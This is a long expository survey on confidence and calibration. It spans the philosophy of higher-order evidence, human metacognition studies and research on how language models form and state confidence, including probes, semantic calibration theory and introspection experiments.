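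There is a stronger case for accuracy than for calibration as an individual reasoner's aim. Calibration matters more to someone who must act on another person's probabilities without seeing the evidence behind them. If a surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 90% chance of success, the patient wants that to mean that nine in ten such operations succeed. Miscalibration is also one component of the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, so anyone who pursues accuracy already has a reason to remove it.

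### Confidence after bad news about oneself

Calibration has a different role when a judge learns something about her own reliability. Philosophers call such information higher-order evidence because it concerns how well she has handled the evidence, not the question itself. Calibrationism is the view that her confidence in a conclusion should match the reliability she can expect of herself, estimated without relying on the reasoning that led her to it.

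A doctor works out from a patient's chart that dose A is right. She is 95% confident, and on an ordinary day she gets 95% of such calculations right. A colleague then tells her that she has been awake for 30 hours and that doctors in her state get only 60% right. Calibrationists say her confidence should fall to 60%. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the warning applies to her, it should fall to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. They say this holds even if her calculation was correct, because a tired doctor who has made a mistake usually feels just as sure. Opponents say she should keep her original confidence if she reasoned well, because the chart supports dose A exactly as strongly as before and her lack of sleep doesn't affect which dose the patient needs.

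Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) examines the idea behind the calibrationist answer. We often treat other people like thermometers, using their opinions as more or less reliable signs of the facts. If the doctor treats her own opinion the same way, she can't trust it over a colleague's without some prior reason to think she is more reliable. But the analogy is imperfect, because someone reading a thermometer usually has nothing else to go on, whereas the doctor also has the chart.

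A second doctor, equally tired, might misread the same chart and conclude that dose B is right. If a conclusion is just a reading, she should be 60% confident in dose B, and she is then as rational as the first doctor, even though the chart favours dose A. *Respecting All the Evidence* (2015), by Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, defends a version of calibrationism that avoids this result, in which expected reliability determines how confident a person should be in whatever the evidence actually favours. Both doctors should then be 60% confident in dose A, so only the first gets it right.

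Miriam Schoenfield, in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015), objected to both versions. If confidence follows the doctor's own conclusion, the chart no longer matters, and in many cases any conclusion is as rational as any other. If confidence follows what the chart favours, the second doctor has to be 60% confident in a dose she has just rejected. To do so she would have to read the chart correctly, but she was meant to lower her confidence because she couldn't count on doing that. This is a strong objection to calibrationism as a complete account of rational belief.

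This objection is weaker against calibrationism as a policy for people who make mistakes, and Schoenfield herself later explained why in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018). She distinguishes the plan that would give the most accurate beliefs if carried out perfectly from the plan that is best to make when one may carry it out badly. The tired doctor's expected Brier score, where lower is better, shows the difference. If she read the chart correctly and was 95% confident, her score would be 0.0475. But if she adopts that plan in her present state, she will be 95% confident and right 60% of the time, for a score of 0.3625. Planning to be 60% confident gives 0.24. She would do best to read the chart without error, but she cannot make that happen just by deciding to.

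## How the human brain tracks its own errors

People notice many of their mistakes without help, although a tired doctor may need a colleague to tell her that she has become unreliable. In simple laboratory tasks, people often realise almost at once that they have pressed the wrong button. Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition. They usually study it by asking people to make many simple decisions and rate their confidence in each, without telling them which were right.

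In a typical task, a participant watches a cloud of moving dots and decides whether they are drifting left or right. Her confidence is most commonly defined as her estimate of the probability that she chose correctly. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three models of how she could form this estimate.

### Three models of confidence

In all three models, the participant gets a noisy piece of evidence, X, from the dots. X follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on +1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left. She answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. With σ = 1, she is correct 84% of the time.

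In the first-order model, the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence. If the two directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²)).

With σ = 1, evidence of 0.05 gives a confidence of 52%, evidence of 0.5 gives 73% and evidence of 2 gives 98%. Confidence can never drop below 50%, because evidence that favoured "left" would have made her answer "left". So even when she feels that she is guessing, she can't conclude that she has made a mistake.

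In the post-decisional model, more evidence can arrive after the choice. Suppose she answers "right" on evidence of 0.5, and a second, equally noisy sample is −1.5. The total is now −1, and the same formula gives a 12% probability that the dots moved right. Her confidence in her answer has fallen below 50%, which in a two-choice task means that she has detected her own error.

In the second-order model, the choice and the confidence rest on two separate samples of evidence, X_act and X_conf, with a correlation of ρ between them. The participant judges her own answer much as she would judge the answer of someone sitting next to her. She doesn't know exactly what the other person saw, but she has her own view of the dots, she knows what the other person answered, and she has some idea of how reliable that person is. For a direction d and an answer a, this gives

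P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d).

The second factor makes her own answer count as evidence. Suppose both samples have σ = 1 and ρ is 0.6. If X_conf is zero, her confidence sample favours neither direction, but she should still be 69% confident in her answer, because it came from a sample that she can't otherwise consult. If she answers "right" and X_conf is −1.5, the confidence sample alone implies a 5% chance that "right" is correct. Her answer raises this to 20%, which is still low enough for her to recognise an error. If the two samples are equally noisy, they become identical as ρ approaches 1, and she loses the ability to detect her own mistakes.

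When the dots move more clearly, people usually become more confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones. All three models reproduce this well-known pattern, so it doesn't help to choose between them. Even the first-order model does so, because an error on a clear display tends to come from evidence that fell only just on the wrong side of zero.

People's ability to detect their own errors rules out the simplest first-order model as a complete account. The speed of this detection is also hard to explain with the post-decisional model. Scalp recordings show an electrical signal, the error-related negativity, at around the moment of a wrong response, which leaves little time for further evidence to build up.

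Only the second-order model predicts that making a choice should improve the confidence rating that follows it. Siedlecka and colleagues had already tested this with anagrams, though Fleming and Daw found the experiment only after running their simulations. Participants who decided whether a word solved an anagram before rating their confidence separated right from wrong answers better than those who gave the rating first. The model also predicts lower average confidence after a choice. Average confidence was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, a magnetic pulse to the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, lowered confidence in correct answers when it favoured the action the participant had not chosen, but it did not change accuracy. This is expected if people use their own actions as evidence, though it doesn't show that they do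 so in every kind of decision.

### Measuring metacognition

Psychologists call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and a person's overall level of confidence "metacognitive bias". The obvious measure of sensitivity is the AUROC of the confidence ratings. But *The future of metacognition research* points out that this rises when the task gets easier, so it reflects skill at the task as well as metacognition.

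Maniscalco and Lau devised a correction based on d′ ("d prime"), the standard measure of how well someone tells two stimuli apart:

d′ = z(share of rightward displays answered "right") − z(share of leftward displays answered "right").

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A participant who answers "right" on 84% of rightward displays and 16% of leftward ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal first-order observer would need to produce the participant's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the metacognitive ratio, which is 1 if she uses the evidence behind her choices as well as that observer would.

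Take three invented participants who all have a d′ of 2 and can rate their confidence only as "high" or "low":

| Participant | "High" when right | "High" when wrong | Meta-d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 59% | 14% | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 59% | 36% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 82% | 42% | 2 | 1 |

Ben's ratings are as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, who would get only 69% of the answers right. Carla has the same sensitivity as Ana but says "high" on weaker evidence, so the two differ only in bias. Carla gives high confidence to more of her errors than Ben does, so one can't judge sensitivity from confident errors alone.

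A ratio below 1 can arise when extra noise enters the confidence judgement. A ratio above 1 is impossible in the first-order model, but Fleming and Daw regularly see such values in data. Their other two models easily explain these values, because in those models the confidence judgement can use evidence that the choice did not.

None of this measures calibration. Suppose the noise in a participant's evidence has σ = 1.5 but she believes σ is 1. On evidence of 1, she will state 88% confidence but be right 71% of the time. Her sensitivity is unaffected because her ratings still come in the right order. Her only error is in how she converts a good signal into a probability. Fleming and Daw produced many patterns of over- and underconfidence by changing only what a simulated participant believed about her own noise.

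Meta-d′ has weaknesses too. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested it and 16 other measures on six large data sets. When he made 2% of the ratings less informative, by lowering confidence after right answers and raising it after wrong ones, average meta-d′ in one data set fell from 1.14 to 0.98, so it does respond to what it is supposed to measure. But it also rose by about 2.5 standard deviations from the hardest condition to the easiest. The ratio removed nearly all of this dependence on difficulty, though it overcorrected slightly. Both measures also tended to rise when Rahnev recoded the ratings towards higher confidence, so neither is fully independent of bias.

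The ratio's worst problem is that a person's score changes from one day to the next. Rahnev compared the scores of 70 people across six days, using a reliability coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and anything under 0.5 counts as poor. Even with 400 decisions per score, the ratio's coefficient was only 0.42. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found poor reliability with the usual number of trials. Ranking individuals by a ratio from a single session therefore seems unwise. Comparisons between groups or conditions are safer, especially if the task is equally hard for everyone.

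### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) compared seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, the foremost part of the brain, with 11 patients with damage to the temporal lobe and 19 healthy people. All the patients had undergone surgery for tumours or epilepsy at least six months earlier.

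Everyone did two tasks of 200 decisions each and rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after every decision. In the perception task, two circles filled with dots appeared for 0.7 seconds, and participants chose the one with more dots. One circle always had 50 dots. The difference shrank by one dot after two right answers in a row and grew by one dot after each wrong answer, which kept everyone's accuracy similar. In the memory task, participants studied lists of 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then saw pairs of one old and one new word and picked the old one.

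| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: correct answers | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Perception: average confidence | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Perception: metacognitive ratio | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Memory: metacognitive ratio | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The patients with anterior prefrontal damage saw the dots as well as the other participants and were about as confident on average, but their confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were right. Their judgements of their own memory were normal. The gap between their perceptual self-judgement and that of healthy people was clear (p = 0.001), and so was the contrast between the two tasks (p = 0.010). The difference from the temporal lobe group was borderline (p = 0.059 or 0.044, depending on the test).

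The result suggests that the brain has no single centre for judging its own performance. It isn't conclusive, because seven patients is a small sample and some of the damage extended into other prefrontal areas. Fleming and colleagues also note that judging one's perception may be more demanding than judging one's memory, in which case damage to a shared system could impair judgements of perception first. Patients with the opposite pattern would rule out that explanation, but the study had none.

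### Changing confidence by stimulation

Brain stimulation lets researchers compare the same person with and without interference. Saccenti, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence*, passed a weak current between two electrodes on the foreheads of 20 young adults for 20 minutes, aiming at the left orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes that helps process rewards and outcomes. In a separate session, at least a week earlier or later, the current ran only briefly at the start and end, so that both sessions felt the same. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, 240 times per session.

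Accuracy was about 70% in both sessions. Under real stimulation, average confidence was 6% higher (p = 0.026) but less informative about whether answers were correct, with a meta-d′ of 0.72 instead of 0.93 (p = 0.048). The rise in confidence probably doesn't explain the fall in meta-d′, since Rahnev found that meta-d′ tends to go up with average confidence.

The evidence is thin, however. Saccenti and colleagues acknowledge that 20 participants gave them little statistical power, and the result for meta-d′ only just passed the usual threshold of 0.05. They didn't compare meta-d′ with d′, or adjust the difficulty to keep each person's accuracy constant. Experiments on animals make the general idea more credible. Komura and colleagues studied monkeys that could decline to answer for a safe reward. When the researchers used a drug to silence part of the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain,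 the monkeys declined more often, although their decisions were as accurate as before.

### Unawareness of one's own deficits

Some people with brain damage don't recognise a disability that is obvious to everyone around them, a condition neurologists call anosognosia. For example, a patient whose arm is paralysed may insist that it works normally. Patients who are unaware of their deficits are less likely to engage with rehabilitation or take their medication.

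Doctors can't measure this unawareness by confidence ratings alone, because it concerns how a patient sees herself in general. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) describes studies of patients with frontal lobe injuries that instead compared the patients' descriptions of their own thinking and personality with their families' descriptions. A large discrepancy suggests poor self-knowledge, although relatives can be wrong too.

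Shimamura and Squire made a more controlled comparison, which Fleming and Dolan also review. They tested people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory that follows long-term alcohol abuse and malnutrition. In tests of this type, patients who can't recall an answer predict whether they would recognise it in a list. The Korsakoff's patients predicted less accurately than other amnesic patients, even though both groups recognised the answers equally well. Memory loss therefore doesn't by itself remove the ability to judge one's own memory. In later studies, people with frontal lobe damage but no amnesia also judged their memory poorly, which suggests that this ability depends on the frontal lobes.

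That seems to conflict with the normal memory judgements of the seven surgical patients, but those patients rated answers they had already given. Predicting future success may depend on other parts of the frontal lobes. Fleming and Dolan cite a study in which damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner underside of the frontal lobe, impaired such predictions but left ordinary confidence ratings intact.

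In the second-order model, insight could fail in three ways. The confidence signal could become too noisy, it could become too closely tied to the decision signal to contradict it, or the patient could hold false beliefs about how reliable she is. The last seems closest to anosognosia, because a patient who still assumes that her arm or her memory works as it used to will explain away individual failures. This is speculative, and Fleming and Daw offer the model only as a possible framework for such disorders.

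### Is human confidence Bayesian?

The models so far treat confidence as a probability that follows from Bayes' rule. Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, suggest that people might instead use the strength of the evidence without turning it into a probability, or rely on rough visual cues, such as how widely the dots are scattered. Adler and Ma, in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, argue that the Bayesian account is a hypothesis and not a definition, because people can rate their confidence sensibly before anyone tells them what the word means.

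Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, found a way to separate probability from strength of evidence in simple two-choice tasks. Suppose a participant says she is confident whenever her evidence exceeds 1. Evidence of exactly 1 means a 62% chance of being right on a hard task (d′ = 0.5), 73% on a medium task (d′ = 1) and 88% on an easy task (d′ = 2). For "confident" to mean at least a 73% chance on every task, she would need evidence of 2 on the hard task but only 0.5 on the easy one. A Bayesian who knows the difficulty adjusts her threshold in this way, while someone who goes by raw evidence keeps it fixed.

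They first analysed data from 20 people who had each judged the tilt of 2,800 striped patches at three levels of contrast. To measure how far the confidence thresholds moved, they divided the difference between the thresholds in the hard and easy conditions by their sum. In the example above, a pure Bayesian would score 0.6 for movement in evidence and 0 for movement in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of being right), while someone who went by raw evidence would score 0 and 0.6. The participants scored 0.09 and 0.44, closer to the raw-evidence pattern. The best model based on raw evidence also fitted every participant's data better than the best Bayesian model did.

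Because these participants had to guess how hard each patch was, Xue and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they announced the difficulty, and a third in which it stayed the same for 120 decisions in a row. In both, the thresholds again moved much less when measured in evidence than in log odds.

Other experiments have raised confidence without improving accuracy. Koizumi and colleagues overlaid stripes tilted left and stripes tilted right, and asked people which had the higher contrast. When they raised the contrast of both while keeping accuracy the same, people became more confident. Rahnev, in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, counts well over 50 studies from the past 15 years in which confidence and accuracy did not change together. Strengthening the whole display usually raises confidence, although a few experiments with coloured patches and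 moving dots found the reverse. These results suggest that confidence depends on how strong the evidence looks and not just on how well it separates the two answers.

Some evidence also supports the Bayesian view. Participants in *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference* chose between four patterns of motion, and their confidence rose with the probability that a Bayesian model assigned to their choice. Adler and Ma found that people account for sensory uncertainty when they report confidence. Neither finding is decisive, because stronger evidence usually makes an answer more probable, so a person whose confidence followed only the strength of the evidence would often look Bayesian. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev write in *Probability versus Evidence* that the two kinds of model remain difficult to tell apart, largely because most experiments offer only two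 choices. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* reports evidence against the strict Bayesian hypothesis when people have more than two choices.

A more promising defence is that people apply Bayes' rule to an incomplete picture of the task. A participant who doesn't know which displays are hard will use one threshold for all of them, and so be overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones. Psychologists have long called this the hard-easy effect. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, reproduced it with such a model, which they tested on monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots and then bet on their answers. But ignorance of the difficulty can't easily explain why the people in Xue and colleagues' second experiment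 barely moved their thresholds when they knew how hard each decision would be.

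## Where a language model's confidence comes from

Psychologists mostly have to measure confidence by asking people how confident they are. Someone with full access to a language model can also record every probability and internal value it computes. This gives them several ways to measure the model's confidence in a single answer, and the results often disagree.

### Five measures of confidence

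Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it writes "It's Canberra". Researchers could measure its confidence in at least five ways, shown here with invented values.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens | 22% |
| P(True) | Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of the token "True" | 81% |
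| Semantic confidence | Draw 50 answers, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group | 62% |
| Verbalized confidence | Ask the model to write down a probability | 95% |
| Probe | Train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal values whether its answers are right | 74% |

Token probability measures how likely the model was to write an answer in those exact words. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, the probability of any one answer can be low because it is split among phrasings such as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". This is mostly not a problem on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter.

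P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). It turns any question into a choice between true and false by asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct, so the wording of the answer matters less. Because the model is assessing a finished answer, P(True) can be high for an answer the model was unlikely to write. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right, and later researchers have built on that method.

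Semantic confidence counts different phrasings of the same answer together. It can be low even when a model knows the answer, because a question may have several right answers. A model asked to name a city in France may divide its answers between Paris, Lyon and Marseille. Semantic confidence can also be high for a wrong answer. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues sampled ten answers from a Llama model for each question in a large trivia set. On some of the questions that the model always got wrong, its answers were scattered, but on others it gave the same wrong answer almost every time. Disagreement between samples therefore reveals the scattered errors but not the repeated ones.

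When a model verbalizes its confidence, it chooses the tokens of "95%" in the same way as any others, so the number may depend on what people tend to write in similar contexts. Verbalized confidence is the only one of the five that most users can see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse.

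A probe is usually a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Researchers fit the weights using answers they have already marked right or wrong. The probe therefore shows what information the activations contain, which may be more than the model uses.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these measures on 100 trivia questions, with models from two families. Verbalized confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. Agreement with three extra samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models sometimes repeated their errors. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

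With so few errors, these figures could easily differ on another 100 questions. Sampling was at a disadvantage because three extra samples allow only four levels of agreement. The verbalized numbers were also somewhat unstable. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again in equivalent words, the scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed an 80% threshold.

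### Why predicting text produces calibration

A base model's semantic confidence is often well calibrated, which is surprising because its training includes no feedback on which of its answers are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on the logarithmic score that base models are trained to minimise.

Possible answers with the same meaning form a group, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in it. Semantic confidence, c, is the probability of the most probable group. A model is calibrated in this sense if that group is right as often as c predicts, for example on 70% of the questions where c is 70%.

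Now suppose that the top group is right on only 60% of those questions. A simple adjustment would then improve the model at its own training task. On each of these questions, multiply the probability of every string in the top group by eᵗ, where t is some fixed number, and then divide all the probabilities by

Z = c·eᵗ + (1 − c)

so that they add up to 1 again. If a is the share of these questions on which the top group is right, the average logarithmic penalty changes by

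ln Z − a·t.

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is c − a, which is 0.1 here, so a slightly negative t lowers the penalty. The best choice, t = −0.44, brings the model's confidence down to 60% and lowers the average penalty per question by 0.023.

If c already equals a, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upward everywhere, no value of t can lower the loss. The same reasoning applies at every level of confidence. A model's semantic confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, a condition Nakkiran and colleagues call local loss optimality. They prove this equivalence for any way of grouping answers, along with an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated exactly when it is nearly optimal in this sense.

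The theorem doesn't explain why training should produce a model like this. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that if a simple adjustment could have lowered the loss, the model would have learned it during training. This is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one, but it remains a conjecture. The closest proven result, from Błasiok and colleagues, is roughly that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, none of those adjustments can much improve the best network of a slightly larger size.

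It also isn't obvious that the adjustment is easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely, the model has to change the probability of its very first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". Let g be the probability that the answer will end up in the top group if the model writes a particular token next. The adjusted probability of that token is proportional to

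(original probability) × [1 + (eᵗ − 1)·g].

With t = −0.44, the bracket is 0.64 for "Paris", where g is 1, and 1 for "Rome", where g is 0. It is 0.75 for "The" if 70% of the answers that begin with "The" go on to name Paris. A model that can work out g at each step, and c at the start, therefore needs only a small extra calculation to make the adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a slightly larger network could contain this adjustment, but training might still fail to find it.

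The complete argument is therefore a conjecture, but it has a condition that researchers can test. A base model should have calibrated semantic confidence on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything. If its answers would be Paris 70% of the time and Rome 30% of the time, it only has to predict that split, not which answer is right.

The questions must also resemble the text the model learned from. TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, fails this requirement, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that poor calibration on it would be consistent with their theory.

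The argument also suggests why base models differ from the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of language models watch the loss on data outside the training set and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care more about the error rate and often continue training while that loss gets worse.

### Tests on base models and assistants

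Nakkiran and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The questions came from two collections of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a written chain of thought. For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the largest group was right. They ran more than 650 of these evaluations.

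Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case. They were about as well calibrated when answering in full sentences as in single words, although a sentence can express the same answer in many more ways. Size made little difference, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that token probabilities are better calibrated in larger base models, so size seems to affect the two measures differently.

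Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't use a proper score, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration after it. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one model, Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, with the usual next-token loss, were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, further trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, was clearly worse calibrated. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, though it covers only one model at one size.

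Base models that reasoned before answering were instead underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems. Suppose a model draws 50 chains of thought for a problem, and 35 reach the right answer while the other 15 make various mistakes. The most common answer is right, but its share, which is taken as the model's confidence, is only 70%. If this happens on every problem, the model is right 100% of the time at 70% confidence. On the easier set, grade-school word problems, the most common answer was almost always right.

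The theory allows for this, because a model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer before it starts. To correct its confidence, it would have to adjust the first word of its reasoning based on the answer it would eventually reach.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly by training small add-ons for Qwen base models of five sizes to predict the model's distribution of final answers from the question, without any reasoning. Across the five sizes and three answer styles, models whose add-ons did this well were also better calibrated. This supports the conjecture, but there were only 15 cases, and nearly all the bad ones involved chains of thought, so some other effect of reasoning could produce much the same pattern. The exception was the smallest model when it answered in sentences. It used no reasoning but was still bad at predicting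 its own answers and badly calibrated, which counts in the theory's favour.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

The theory covers semantic confidence, not the number a model writes when a user asks how sure it is. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B produces that number when rating its answers to trivia questions. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might do so automatically as it finishes the answer and store the result.

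Two tokens in the prompt help to separate these possibilities: the line break immediately after the answer and the colon just before the model writes its rating. Computation at any token can use only earlier tokens, so at the line break nothing indicates that anyone will ask for a rating.

Kumaran and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes high from low confidence. Shifting the activations along this direction at the line break raised or lowered the model's confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The same shift had its strongest effect at the colon in layers 30 to 35, and it had no effect at the token just after the line break. The researchers then copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, and the rating fell even though the question and answer were unchanged.

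In another experiment, researchers blocked the colon's direct access to the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21% with a shortened prompt but had no effect with the full prompt, perhaps because the information could also travel through the many tokens in between.

Together these results are good evidence that the model stores a confidence signal as soon as it has answered. Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in a smaller Qwen model and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. They think a model's stated confidence comes mainly, but not only, from this stored signal.

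The content of the stored signal is less clear. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in the model's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues see this as support for a second-order account like Fleming and Daw's, in which confidence rests on partly different information from the decision. However, the additional information didn't make the ratings better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the average token probability of the model's answers.

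Activations can also contain information that has no effect on what the model states. Probes could detect whether an answer was right even from tokens where pushing the activations didn't change the rating. *HalluSAE* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into about 131,000 separate features. It identifies four features, each linked to a particular type of false statement, such as a shifted number or a confusion between two entities. Features like these may help to detect errors, but the model doesn't necessarily use them when it rates its own answers.

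*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, provides better evidence that models use a more general confidence signal. Researchers gave models the option of declining to answer. The models declined less often when the researchers raised the internal confidence signal and more often when they lowered it.

### Self-knowledge or imitation?

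Models learn from text in which people often say how sure they are, so a model may write "I'm 90% sure" only because the phrase fits the context. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier experiments in which phrases of certainty in the prompt, such as "I'm sure", made models less accurate. The researchers who ran them concluded that stated confidence imitates the language of the training text.

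In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for evidence of imitation in the training data. For each test question, they retrieved training documents that resembled the question and the model's answer, and others that resembled the request for a confidence rating and the rating given. They then estimated how strongly each document influenced the output by comparing how training on the document would change the model with how training on the output would change it.

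They summarised the results as a ratio, which is above 1 if the documents about the subject usually had more influence than the documents about confidence. For OLMo 2, a model with public training data, the ratio was 0.78 in the 13-billion-parameter version, which suggests imitation, but 1.42 in the 7-billion-parameter version.

Even the lower figure is weak evidence. The ratios changed only slightly, to 0.75 and 1.41, when Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out of the calculation. They treat this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the ratio is little help in explaining why a model wrote 95% rather than 60%.

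In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted tests from animal research to study whether models can use their own confidence, without asking them to state it. In one game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim was for the two to get as many right answers as possible. A model that can use its own confidence should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong. It could also choose by visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, so Ackerman controlled for these.

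Many models showed some ability of this kind, and newer ones generally showed more, but it was weak. Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, counting reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately. The correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had got the question right in an earlier test never exceeded 0.3. The correlation between that decision and the spread of the model's token probabilities reached nearly 0.5. Some models rarely passed on a question even when the teammate had a perfect record, so they may have had a usable signal and not used it.

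Other researchers think such results fall short of self-knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for it. The first is privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with hunger. You know you are hungry without observing your own behavior, while others have to infer it from outward signs. Similarly, a model's report must depend on its internal states and not just on clues in the text that anyone could use. The second condition is that the model must represent its own states as such. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain value got too high might always be right, but it would only be reacting to that value.

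Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well or better, so the task didn't require access to internal states.

In the other experiment, models had to detect whether researchers had artificially inserted a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues added cases in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. In these cases too, four openly available models often reported that someone had tampered with their activations. They seem to have detected that something was unusual without identifying the cause. The original experiment used Claude models, whose activations outsiders cannot access, so Singh and colleagues' result may not apply to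 them.

The experiments that altered internal confidence are stronger evidence of privileged access, because they changed the model's behaviour while the text stayed the same. They don't show that a model represents its confidence as a fact about itself, and Kumaran and colleagues leave that question open. Calibration doesn't require such a representation, because a signal can be useful without being self-knowledge.

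What the signal responds to still matters, because it determines which errors the judge can notice. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten fairly small models, each with a probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). This is much worse than in Meyer and colleagues' test, perhaps because the models had to rate themselves before answering. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics the training had not covered.

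In many cases, though, the models had learned to predict how consistent their answers would be, not how accurate. Yax and colleagues define consistency as

1 − H / ln M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy by their measure is 1%, but its consistency is 88%.

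On medical questions, one Qwen model's trained confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although its real accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, where the test problems were much more like the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across the models, the ability to predict consistency developed early in training and carried over to other subjects, while the ability to predict accuracy came later and worked only on questions similar to the training data.

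This fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, in which calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers, not on its ability to identify the correct ones. A model can make consistent errors and still be calibrated if those errors are rare enough, but its semantic confidence won't identify them.

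## When feedback makes people calibrated and when it fails

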